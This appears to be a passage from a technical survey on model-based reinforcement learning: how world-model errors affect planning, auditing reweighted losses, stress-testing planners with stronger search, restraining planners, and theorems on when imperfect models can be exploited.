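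Finally, the planner may never depend on the neglected cases. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) trained world models using only the reward that an agent earned with them. In a car-racing game, the model tended to ignore the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view. Gaps like this sometimes made no difference to the agent's performance. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) tries to create such gaps by removing irrelevant parts of the images that the model learns to reconstruct.

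Which gaps are harmless depends on the goal. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on recordings of one task and used them to plan for another in the same environment. The new tasks contain only familiar positions and actions, but in combinations that are rare in the recordings. In one original task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block, so when the agent is far from the block, it nearly always moves towards it. A model trained on these recordings did poorly when the agent had to avoid the block, probably because the model had learned to predict that the agent would approach the block whatever action it took. Models that received exact positions instead of images also did worse on new goals.

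Nam and colleagues tested models trained for prediction, with no weighting by value or regret. Even so, some cases had more influence than others because of the recordings themselves. An auditor therefore needs a comparison model trained on the same data without extra weights, or they may blame the weights for gaps that appear without them.

### Same total error, different success

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) measures how much the position of errors matters by placing them by hand. It uses an eight-by-eight grid divided by a wall with one door. An agent has to fetch a key, open the door and reach a goal within 60 steps.

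Six of the twelve state variables matter for the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a fixed colour, a bit that flips at every step, and two objects that move at random. To confirm this, the team computed the exact optimal values and changed one variable at a time. Only the first six affected the value.

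The team made 48 models by adding noise to the true dynamics, with separate noise levels for relevant and irrelevant variables. The same planner searched four steps ahead in each model. For every model they measured

$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\Big]$$

where $\hat s_{t,j}$ is the prediction for variable $j$ after $t$ steps. Total error gives all twelve variables a weight of 1/12. Decision-relevant prediction error, or relevant error for short, gives the six relevant ones 1/6 each and the rest nothing.

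| Noise added to | Total error | Relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant variables | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant variables | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |
| Irrelevant variables, heavily | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |

The two middle models differ by less than 1% in total error, but their success rates differ by 60 percentage points. The last model has twelve times their total error, but planning with it works as well as planning with the true dynamics.

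Across these 48 models and seven trained ones, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for relevant error. Among the 48 alone, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.98. The strong correlation for relevant error is partly built in, because the planner scores a predicted state using only its relevant variables, so errors in the others can't affect the decision. The weak correlation for total error is more informative.

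Small errors in relevant variables did little harm, because the planner rounds each position to the nearest square. Success was still 97% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 squares, but it fell to 69% at 0.25 squares and 37% at 0.35. Searching further ahead made noise in relevant variables more harmful, but noise in irrelevant variables remained harmless.

In a second task, the fixed colour determines which of two squares is the goal and which is a hazard. The team compared a model with noise on the colour and one with equal noise on the flipping bit. Both succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the second task, the model with the noisy colour dropped to 82%, while the other stayed at 97%. The model that failed more often had slightly lower total error, 0.310 against 0.333.

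These experiments show that moving an error can be very harmful, and that a harmless error can become harmful when the task changes. The team placed the errors itself, so the experiments don't show that training moves them.

### What happened in trained models

Wang and colleagues also trained small neural networks on recorded transitions and planned two steps ahead with them. The last column below, the error on the irrelevant variables, is calculated from the two columns before it. Because half the variables are relevant, it equals twice the total error, minus the error on the relevant variables.

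| Training | Transitions | Success | Total error | Relevant error | Irrelevant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on key pickups and door openings | 20,000 | 79% | 0.128 | 0.043 | 0.213 |
| Equal weights | 20,000 | 75% | 0.145 | 0.076 | 0.214 |
| Less weight on relevant variables | 20,000 | 40% | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.231 |
| More weight on relevant variables | 20,000 | 35% | 0.111 | 0.020 | 0.202 |
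| Relevant variables only | 20,000 | 4% | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.193 |
| Equal weights | 12,000 | 70% | 0.355 | 0.383 | 0.327 |
| Equal weights | 4,000 | 47% | 0.187 | 0.125 | 0.249 |

Extra weight on the relevant variables lowered the error on both the relevant and the irrelevant ones, yet success dropped from 75% to 35%. If reweighting had only moved the error, the irrelevant error should have risen. Training on the relevant variables alone gave the lowest relevant error, but the planner almost never reached the goal. One possible reason the irrelevant error didn't rise is that two layers of 256 neurons had enough capacity for such a small world.

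Wang and colleagues attribute the 4% to drift. When a model predicts several steps ahead, its output becomes its next input. The colour is always 0 or 1 in the data, but a model that never learned to predict it might output 3, and would then have to predict the agent's position from a state unlike any in training. So a variable that is irrelevant to the reward can still affect the accuracy of the model's other predictions. This explanation requires that the model still took the dropped variables as inputs, and the paper doesn't say whether it did.

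Drift may not be the whole explanation, because the error measurements also fed each model its own predictions for ten steps, and the relevant error stayed low. But those measurements used recorded actions, whereas the planner tries every sequence. The noise that the team added during planning may also have contributed. Without it, the agent tended to go round in circles. The noise on each variable was proportional to the model's remaining error on it, so the models with the lowest relevant error received the least noise on the relevant variables. Giving every model the same noise would show whether this mattered.

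Compared with equal weights, putting extra weight on key events reduced the relevant error and left the irrelevant error the same. Success rose by four points, but the standard errors were seven and three points, so the rise may be due to chance.

Another network shows why rare events deserve separate attention. It learned from 12,000 random transitions, few of which were key pickups. Its average error on the carrying variable was only 0.070, but at a pickup it predicted 0.19 for that variable, which must exceed 0.5 for the door to open. No plan in the model could get through the wall, and the agent never reached the goal.

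Relevant error ranks the seven trained models in the table exactly as total error does. Both have a correlation of +0.43 with success, so the models with more error tended to do slightly better. Relevant error predicted success well only for the models with hand-placed noise.

The team also tried to estimate relevance from data by fitting a value function with a learned model, changing one variable at a time and recording how much the value changed. This put 39–42% of the weight on irrelevant variables, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error. VaGraM, which takes its weights from a learned value function, had similar trouble when its robot's observations contained many distracting variables. When Wang and colleagues wrongly counted the colour as relevant, the correlation among the 48 models weakened from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant variables made no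 difference, but only because all six relevant variables had the same noise.

All of this evidence comes from one preprint about a toy world, with seven trained variants and a planner that knows the exact optimal values. The preprint also gives conflicting figures for the total error of the model trained with equal weights on 20,000 transitions. Its breakdown by variable implies about 0.03, but its main results give 0.145. The results from learned models justify testing reweighting carefully, but they are too limited to settle whether it moves errors in general.

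### Errors that appear when the reward changes

Sharma and colleagues measured the error in each variable in a more realistic setting, a simulator of brain tumours under chemotherapy. They used linear models, which can't represent the simulator's true dynamics. The training reward weighted shrinking the tumour at 0.75 and limiting the drug at 0.25. The table gives the root mean squared error of each prediction.

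| Variable | Likelihood | Decision-focused | Trained over a range of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug concentration | 0.142 | 3.936 | 1.699 |
| Growing tumour tissue | 0.873 | 3.476 | 2.358 |
| Dormant tumour tissue | 6.804 | 7.527 | 7.412 |
| Damaged dormant tissue | 5.193 | 5.917 | 5.298 |

Decision-focused training increased the error on all four variables, including the three tumour measures that the reward mostly depended on, rather than moving error from one variable to another. Treatment decisions still improved under that reward. Several decision-focused models did equally well on the training reward but very differently on other rewards, so the training reward did not determine which errors remained.

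The last column shows their remedy, which maximizes the average return over a range of rewards while requiring the return on the original reward to stay near its previous level. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, treatment planned with this model shrank the tumour by about 35%, compared with 20% for the decision-focused model. For patients who could tolerate more, treatment planned with either model shrank it by about 50%. A developer has to know the range of likely rewards beforehand. The model's predictions are also still much worse than those of the likelihood-trained model.

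The team also used records of 5,939 intensive-care stays. The decision-focused model learned from a reward based on blood pressure and kidney function, and its estimated performance dropped significantly when the reward shifted towards oxygen levels and consciousness. The likelihood-trained model was less sensitive to the change but did poorly overall. These estimates come from past records, and nobody has tested the policies on patients.

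A drop in performance after the reward changes doesn't prove that the training loss moved the errors. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) tested MuZero in a world with two goals. The experiment lowered the better goal's reward below the other's, then let the agent practise only near the changed goal. With a good model, the agent should have switched to the other goal even when it started outside the practice area. MuZero fell well short of this. Its value-based loss seems a plausible cause, but *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, whose models learn to predict images and rewards, also adapted poorly in a similar test.

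Wan and colleagues then compared two simple agents with the same kind of one-step model. The agent that updated the values of randomly chosen states adapted, while the one that updated only its current state did not. The way an agent uses its model can therefore cause a failure that looks like an error in the model.

### Auditing errors before and after reweighting

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting errors by variable for a stated task and planner, comparing models at equal total error, and checking critical events separately. A team can use these ideas to compare a model before and after reweighting:

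1. Train two models that differ only in the weights of the loss, with the same network, data and number of updates. Repeat both with several random seeds.
2. Measure the error of each variable over several steps, in its own units, on held-out recordings. Where it is safe, or in a simulator, measure it again on plans that the planner chose.
3. List the rare events that decide the outcome, such as a grasp, a collision or the end of an episode. Count how often each model misses them and how often it predicts them wrongly.
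4. Plan with both models for several other rewards, using the same planner. Include at least one with a new safety penalty.

Errors at events can be hard to see in a model that predicts video. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, ran released Atari world models for 60 steps and replaced some of the predicted transitions with real ones. Replacing those around a reward or the end of an episode removed a median of 70% of the error in predicted return, compared with 17% for the same number of random transitions and 15% for those with the largest pixel error. The frames around events looked no worse than the others. When the team ranked eight plans from each starting position, replacing the transitions around events also cut the median normalized regret of the top plan from 0.565 to 0.141. Running this test on both models would show whether reweighting had fixed the errors at the events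 that matter.

Models with a learned hidden state present another difficulty, because their variables have no names. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, start several plans from the same state and divide the error into a part that all the plans share and a part that differs between them:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\lVert p_j-z_j\rVert^2=\lVert\bar p-\bar z\rVert^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\lVert(p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\rVert^2$$

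Here $p_j$ is the predicted outcome of plan $j$, $z_j$ is the real one, and bars denote averages over the $K$ plans. Suppose two plans move a cart 10 and 12 metres, and further is better. If a model predicts 15 and 17, its mean squared error is 25, all of it from the 5-metre error that both predictions share, and it ranks the plans correctly. A model that predicts 12 and 10 ranks them wrongly, even though its mean squared error is only 4, because none of that error is shared.

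The shared part of the error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task that Min and colleagues tested. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences led to better choices than correcting only the shared part, although it left more total error. Shared errors are not always harmless, though, since correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks with another model. Training methods aimed at these errors improved some measurements, but 72 training runs did not establish any further gain in planning.

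The comparison between the two models can then guide what the team does next.

| After reweighting | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls on the weighted cases and stays the same elsewhere | Training removed error | Keep the weights |
| Error falls on the weighted cases, rises elsewhere, and other tasks go worse | Training moved error | Enlarge the model, add some unweighted loss, or train over a range of rewards |
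| Error rises nearly everywhere, but the original task goes better | The model makes useful mistakes | Don't use its predictions as forecasts or in safety checks |
| Error falls on recordings, but the original task goes worse | Errors on the planner's own actions, drift, or a fault in the planner | Measure errors along the chosen plans, and run the planner with the true dynamics |

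## Testing the trained model with a stronger search

An audit can list a model's errors, but it doesn't show which ones a planner will find. A team can find out by keeping the model fixed, letting the planner search harder, and measuring the real results of the plans it chooses. If real results get worse while predicted results keep improving, the extra search is finding plans that the model overrates.

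The five actions from the retraining example have true values of 8, 7, 3, 2 and 9, and the first model predicts 7.5, 7, 9, 10 and 4.

| Actions the planner considers | Predicted value of its choice | Real value of its choice | Real value if it searched the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 to 3 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 to 4 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| All five | 10 | 2 | 9 |

The narrowest search does best with this model because it never includes the overrated actions. With the true values, a wider search never does worse than a narrower one.

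A search can become stronger by trying more candidates or by dropping a restriction on which ones it may try. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of world-model safety that the planner's search distribution determines which parts of the learned dynamics matter most. A good test result therefore holds only for the planner and search budget used in the test.

### Searching MuZero's model without its policy

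MuZero is a natural candidate for this test because of its value-based loss. Its tree search relies on a policy prior, a network trained to imitate the actions that earlier searches preferred. At each step the search tries the action with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average value found for the action so far, $\pi(a)$ is its probability under the prior, $N(a)$ is how often the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of tries. The factor $c$ is about 1.25 in a small search and grows slowly.

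He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, examined how much the agent depends on this prior. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

For the agent's own behaviour, the models' error was close to zero over short action sequences but grew with sequence length, up to ten steps in the first two tasks and five in Breakout. Training had covered sequences of these lengths, so the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their data. The team also checked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other tasks. The models' error was larger for sequences that the behaviour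 policy was less likely to take.

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also made large errors about policies the same agent learned later. A search meant to improve the agent has to recognize such policies as good. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for different policies to earn visibly different rewards.

He and colleagues then ran what they call free search, which replaces the prior with equal probabilities for all actions. They also removed MuZero's learned value estimates and had the search finish each trajectory with random actions in the model, so the results would depend only on the model. For comparison, they ran the same searches with the true dynamics.

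| Task | Learned model, free search | Learned model, search with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some degree, but much worse than with the true dynamics | Beats the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Beats the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations but doesn't beat the prior alone |

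Even where search with the prior helped, it improved on the prior much less than the same search with the true dynamics did.

The Breakout failure is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. In the other two tasks, removing the prior hurt performance more with the learned model than with the true dynamics, but not in Breakout. An unguided search may be too weak for that game. The test is also harsher than normal use. In Lunar Lander, the search could run the model for up to 128 steps, although training had covered only ten, and the model's predictions are worst for random actions.

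The prior helps partly because the search wastes fewer simulations on bad actions. It also keeps the search where the model is accurate, because it imitates the behaviour policy and therefore favours actions that the data cover. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, He et al. found that value errors were smaller on the trajectories the search tried with the prior than on those it tried without it. So when MuZero avoids exploiting its model, it does so partly because the prior restricts the search, and the model may still overrate many actions that the search seldom tries.

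This restraint weakens as the search grows. MuZero scales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1. For an untried action with a prior probability of 0.01, the second term of the formula is about 0.13 after 100 tries of other actions. After 10,000 it would be about 1.7, more than the whole range of $Q$, so the search will have tried the action by then.

### Giving MuZero more simulations

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) left the prior in place and gave trained MuZero agents up to 625 simulations per move. The agents had trained with 10 to 50. Across seven tasks, the median score at 625 simulations was 4.7 percentage points below that of the normal search. Scores rose slightly on a swing-up task and the puzzle game Sokoban but fell on a simplified Pacman game. When the team moved the Pacman agents to new mazes, more search raised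 scores slightly up to 125 simulations and then lowered them sharply.

When the search used the true simulator instead of the model, scores in the new mazes still fell, but only at 3,125 simulations or more. The model can't have caused that fall. Hamrick and colleagues attribute it to errors in the value network and the policy prior, which the search still used.

They also tried a breadth-first search that ignores the prior, tries every action in turn and picks the one with the highest value. Scores collapsed, and again this happened even with the true simulator. The value network had probably learned little about actions the agent rarely takes, and the new search considered all of them. It also took the highest value found along each branch, whereas MuZero takes the average. Suppose the values along a branch are wrong by +3, −2 and −1. The average error is zero, but a search that keeps the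 maximum will tend to keep the overestimate.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) found that prediction errors cancelled out in Go. Errors in single predictions grew as the model looked further ahead, but averages over 15 or 30 steps were much more accurate. In Pong, averaging made no difference, because the errors mostly had the same sign.

They then varied the number of simulations in five games. More search improved play in Go on a small board and in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. It made no difference in Pong, which the agent had already mastered. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The models were also less accurate in the Atari games than in the board games, so the results are consistent with the idea that a more accurate model can be searched more heavily before play gets worse.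 However, all five models were also trained to reconstruct observations, so this isn't a test of value-based training alone.

In Gomoku, the search even continued past the end of the game and placed stones on occupied points, because MuZero's model doesn't enforce the rules. A larger search spent more of its simulations on positions after the end. This did little harm, since the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond it. So a stronger search can reach a model's absurd predictions without being able to exploit them.

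Evidence on newer agents is less direct. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (2026) examined released TD-MPC2 models of several sizes in one environment. The largest, with 317 million parameters, still had a small reward error (0.091). But its simulated trajectories were off by 2.62, compared with 0.91 for the next worst model, and its return with planning collapsed to 0.9. A developer who checked only reward predictions would have missed the problem. The paper compares models of different sizes, so it doesn't show what a stronger search would do to any one of them.

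### Longer searches in models that predict image features

Exploitation also occurs without value-based training. Tian and colleagues tested released models that predict the features a neural network extracts from camera images. The planner looks for actions whose predicted final features are closest to those of a goal image. Like PETS, it searches by repeated sampling, drawing 300 action sequences in each of 30 iterations. The team ran this search once per problem and executed the current plan after every iteration.

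In a task called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The share of plans that reached the goal peaked at 0.56 after 11 search iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. When the search ran for 60 iterations, the share fell to 0.28. After 10 iterations, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their real costs. After 20, only 44% did, so by then the planner was choosing plans mostly on the model's errors.

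The cause was a fault in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the recorded images, but only one in the stored positions. The model's validation loss was normal, but the model predicted only half the true change in the agent's position for each action. The longer search found plans whose actions were too large, and these plans reached the goal in the model but missed it in the simulator.

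Tian and colleagues take the problems solved by the plan from at least one iteration and report the share that the final plan fails, which they call the adversarial rate. This rate was between 14% and 68% in seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, and at most 8% in the other six.

This rate can make a long search look worse than it is. On Wall, 122 of 148 problems had a working plan at some iteration, and 64 of these (52%) failed at the end. But some plans succeed briefly and then fail again as the search moves around, so the 122 problems were not all solved at the same iteration. The best iteration solved about 83 problems and the last solved 58, so stopping at the best one would have solved about 25 more problems, not 64. A team should therefore report the success curve along with the adversarial rate.

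The prediction-based scores described earlier did little better than guessing at flagging bad plans. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of good plans from bad, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. The best of the other scores reached 0.63.

Stronger search often helps, though a long search hurts performance with some models. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that a wider search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4% on Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block. The learned planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* improved with up to eight refinement steps, and more steps made no noticeable difference.

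Lower prediction error doesn't show which kind a model is. Tian and colleagues corrected some internal averages in a released model for a two-room navigation task. This cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

### Running the test

A team needs a reliable simulator, or a machine on which bad plans do no damage. The test then takes five steps:

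1. Freeze the model, the value function, the policy and the rule that scores plans. Choose about 50 starting positions that nobody used to tune the planner.
2. Run the planner from each position. Save its plan and the predicted result after every iteration, and continue well past the normal budget. For a tree search, repeat the search with more and more simulations.
3. Execute every saved plan from its own starting position, without replanning, and record the real result.
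4. Loosen the planner's restrictions, for instance by giving all actions equal prior probability or sampling from a wider range, and repeat.
5. Repeat the searches with the true dynamics in place of the learned model.

Replanning can hide the problem. The released planner for Wall stops each search after ten iterations and plans again from wherever the agent ended up. It reached 0.88 with two such plans, while a single search of 30 iterations reached 0.39.

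The team should compare results position by position, since some positions are much harder than others. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) records whether each episode succeeds at each planning budget, to find a smaller budget that works nearly as well. The same records can also be used to detect a budget that is too large. Suppose 12 positions fail only with the long search and 3 fail only with the short one. If both searches were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time.

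If real results fall with the learned model but not with the true dynamics, the model's errors are the likely cause. If they fall with both, as in the new Pacman mazes, the team should look at the value function or the scoring rule. If results are poor with both from the start, that suggests the search is weak, as in *IMWM* (2026). Replacing its learned model with the true dynamics hardly improved success, and lowered it on one task.

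The simulator can also cause failures. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, found that their simulator sometimes returned a mosaic of nine tiles instead of a normal camera image during planning, without any error message. A team that missed this would have blamed the model or the search for the failures. Looking at some images from failed plans is an easy way to catch such problems.

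### Restraining the planner

If a model fails the test, the team can repair it or restrain the planner. Tian and colleagues compared several ways of restraining the planner, using the same 148 Wall problems.

| Change | Success of the final plan |
|---|---|
| None | 0.39 |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 0.52 |
| Stop the search early | 0.56 |
| Penalize disagreement among five models | 0.61 |
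| Check each planned action against the prediction | 0.64 |
| Check the sum of each block of five actions (round-trip check) | 0.76 |
| Fine-tune the model on labels corrected with the simulator | 0.82 |
| Fine-tune the model on labels read from the images | 0.85 |

The round-trip check uses a small network $g$, trained on real transitions, that estimates from two successive states which actions led from one to the other. The planner applies it to the states that the model predicts for a candidate plan and compares the answer with the planned actions. These models predict one state for every block of five actions, and many blocks lead to the same state. An agent that moves two units and then none ends up where it would after moving one unit twice. The two states therefore can't determine each action, and the check compares only the sum $s(a_t)$ of the actions in block $t$:

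$$r = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \big\rVert^2, \qquad \text{cost} = \hat c + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\, r$$

Here $\hat z_t$ are the predicted states, $H$ is the number of blocks, and $\hat c$ is the predicted cost. The ratio of standard deviations over the current candidates puts both terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a block of actions along one axis adds up to 10, but the model predicts movement that usually comes from actions adding up to 5. The mismatch for that block is $(5-10)^2 = 25$, which moves the plan down the ranking. The check only has to penalize overrated plans more than good ones for the same problem, even though it can't tell in general which plans will fail.

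On Wall, the check cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%, and it added at most 3.1% to planning time on the tasks that were timed. It raised success for all seven planners with high adversarial rates, five of them significantly. None of the other planners improved significantly, and some did worse. On Push-T, for example, success with one model fell from 0.67 to 0.52. A team should therefore test whether its planner exploits the model before adding the check.

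Some exploitation probably remains. With 60 iterations instead of 30, success on Wall with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The check would probably also miss a predicted movement that matches the actions but is impossible, such as walking through a wall at normal speed.

Penalizing disagreement requires several models, and it works only where they disagree. On Wall, the five models may have shared the error in the labels, which would explain why the penalty helped less than the round-trip check.

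A policy prior also restrains the search, by favouring actions that the policy already takes. It needs no second model and no particular relation between actions and states. But it steers the search away from good actions that the policy rarely takes, which limits how much planning can improve on the policy. Nobody has compared all three restraints on the same model, so the Wall results don't show where a policy prior would rank.

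Agents that plan while they learn can apply a similar restraint during training. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) found that TD-MPC2 persistently overestimates values. Its planner collects the data, but the value function belongs to a separate learned policy that would act differently. The value estimates are therefore unreliable for some of that policy's actions, and the planner amplifies the errors. The remedy keeps the policy close to the planner's past choices. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), which builds on this method, writes the policy's loss as

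$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(z,a)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathcal{H}[\pi] \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[-\log \mu(a \mid z)\big]$$

where $z$ is the encoded state, $Q(z,a)$ is the estimated value of an action, $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's randomness, and $\mu$ is the distribution that the planner used when it collected the data. If the planner gave an action a probability density of 0.5, the last term adds $0.69\beta$. For a density of 0.001 it adds $6.9\beta$.

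A team can also restrain the planner after the search. The method in *Second Thoughts* (2026) compares the proposed plan with repeated simulations of what the policy would do, and uses the variation among these simulations to set the margin by which the plan must beat them. This guards against plans that look better by chance but, as the paper acknowledges, not against a model that overrates a plan every time.

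Restraining the planner takes less work than retraining the model, and it helps even when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. But it leaves the model's errors in place, so a team that later gives the planner more time or a new task has to run the test again. On Wall, correcting the labels worked better than any restraint and cut the adversarial rate to between 3% and 5%.

### Comparing value-based and likelihood training

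None of these results shows whether value-based training makes a model easier to exploit than likelihood training does. MuZero's model failed under free search, but He and colleagues did not compare it with a likelihood-trained model. Tian and colleagues tested feature predictors, but on different tasks and with a different planner.

For a matched comparison, the team would train the two models under the same controls as the audit of reweighted models, so that they differ only in the loss. The training data have to be fixed in advance, because agents that collect their own data would soon have different recordings. The value-based model should have no additional reconstruction or self-prediction loss. Both models would need the same reward information and the same method for estimating values. The team would then run the five-step test, including the free search, on both models.

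It would also help to have both models rank the same list of plans before either guides a search. *pico-WAM* (2026) does this with two models and 256 candidate plans, then runs the chosen plans in a simulator. If the value-based model chose better plans from a fixed list but lost its lead as the search widened, its remaining errors would be in places a planner can reach. If it kept its lead at every search budget, training would have reduced the errors that matter for that planner and task.

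Several studies meet part of this standard. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compares two models with the same network, one predicting future features and the other future observations. The feature model's performance declined less as noise increased and goals took more steps to reach, but neither model learned from values.

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) trained MuZero with and without additional losses on 16 video games and tested it on new levels. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.50 for MuZero alone, 0.57 with image reconstruction, 0.63 with a contrastive loss and 0.64 with self-prediction. In one game, the model trained with only MuZero's own loss lost track of the player's character within a few steps, but adding reconstruction prevented this. This suggests that a value-based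 loss can miss details that matter even for the task the model was trained on. On robot tasks with new rewards, the additional losses gave no clear benefit. All the experiments kept the value-based loss, and they did not vary the strength of the search.

Hamrick and colleagues compared different uses of search, such as choosing training actions or computing training targets. They also repeated some of these experiments with a reconstruction loss, again keeping the value-based loss. The model became slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of results did not change.

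He et al. suggested repeating their analysis with models trained on other losses. No published study appears to have done this with matched models and increasingly strong search.

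## Working out what the model can guarantee

A stress test covers only the searches that a team ran. To claim anything about a stronger planner, the team needs a theorem about the model itself.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* bases its theorems on a definition that leaves the planner out. Let $J(\pi)$ be the real return of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ the return that the model predicts. For a given reward and set of policies, the model is exploitable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

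$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

In the example with five actions, the model no longer overrated any action after retraining, but it still ranked action 5, the best one, below action 1. That model is exploitable by this definition. So is a model that ranks the best policy first but puts two poor ones in the wrong order, even though that mistake wouldn't hurt a planner that finds the top policy.

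### Why almost every imperfect model misranks something

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. An imperfect model cannot be exploited over such a set only if the policies have the same ranking in the model as in reality, or if all of them are worth the same in the model or in reality.

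The proof compares gradients. In an environment with two states and two actions, a policy consists of two numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. Suppose that near some policy, the real return rises by 1 per unit increase in the first number and doesn't depend on the second, while the predicted return rises by 1 per unit increase in either. Raising the first number by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.02 then raises the real return by 0.01 but lowers the predicted return by 0.01, so the old and new policies form a misranked pair.

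Such a change exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions. If they point in the same direction at every policy, a change that doesn't affect the real return doesn't affect the predicted return either. The predicted return is then an increasing function of the real one, so both rank policies in the same order.

With finitely many states and actions, a model that ranked every policy in one small region correctly would rank all policies correctly. This is because the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behaviour in any small region determines it everywhere.

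This also applies to near-optimal policies. Those within 0.1 of the best return include a small neighbourhood, so the model misranks some of them. Choosing the wrong one lowers the return by at most 0.1, but a planner can identify only the policies that are near-optimal in the model, and those may be much worse in reality. The same reasoning applies to a planner that has to stay close to a trusted policy. Unless the planner can choose only from a finite list, this restriction can make misrankings smaller but can't remove them all.

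The theorem doesn't cover finite lists, such as five prepared action sequences. An imperfect model may rank a list like that correctly, though the paper leaves open when such models exist.

### The safe horizon

Many of these misrankings may be too small to matter, so the paper also defines a version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality and the other is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model.

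Whether this can happen depends on the worst transition error $\delta$ and on how far ahead the planner looks. For one state and action, the transition error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities of each next state. It lies between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the largest such error for any state and action. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that count. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no set of policies makes the model $\varepsilon$-exploitable as long as the effective horizon is at most

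$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Worst error $\delta$ | Safe horizon (steps) | Largest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 11 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 101 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.7 | 0.733 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 32 | 0.969 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Cutting the worst error by a factor of 100 lengthens the horizon only about ninefold. If rewards run from 0 to 10, the tolerances in the table become 10 and 1.

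The formula rests on the simulation lemma, a standard result that limits how far a wrong model can misjudge any policy's value. According to *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), the original version was so loose that it became useless at the large discount factors common in practice. Their version can't be improved. With $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, it gives for every policy

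$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \;\leq\; B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

For $h = 11$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. Suppose that $\pi$ is better than $\pi'$ by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality, but worse by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model. The two gaps add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Their sum also equals the model's error on one policy plus its error on the other, so it is at most $2B$. If $B$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, no such pair of policies exists.

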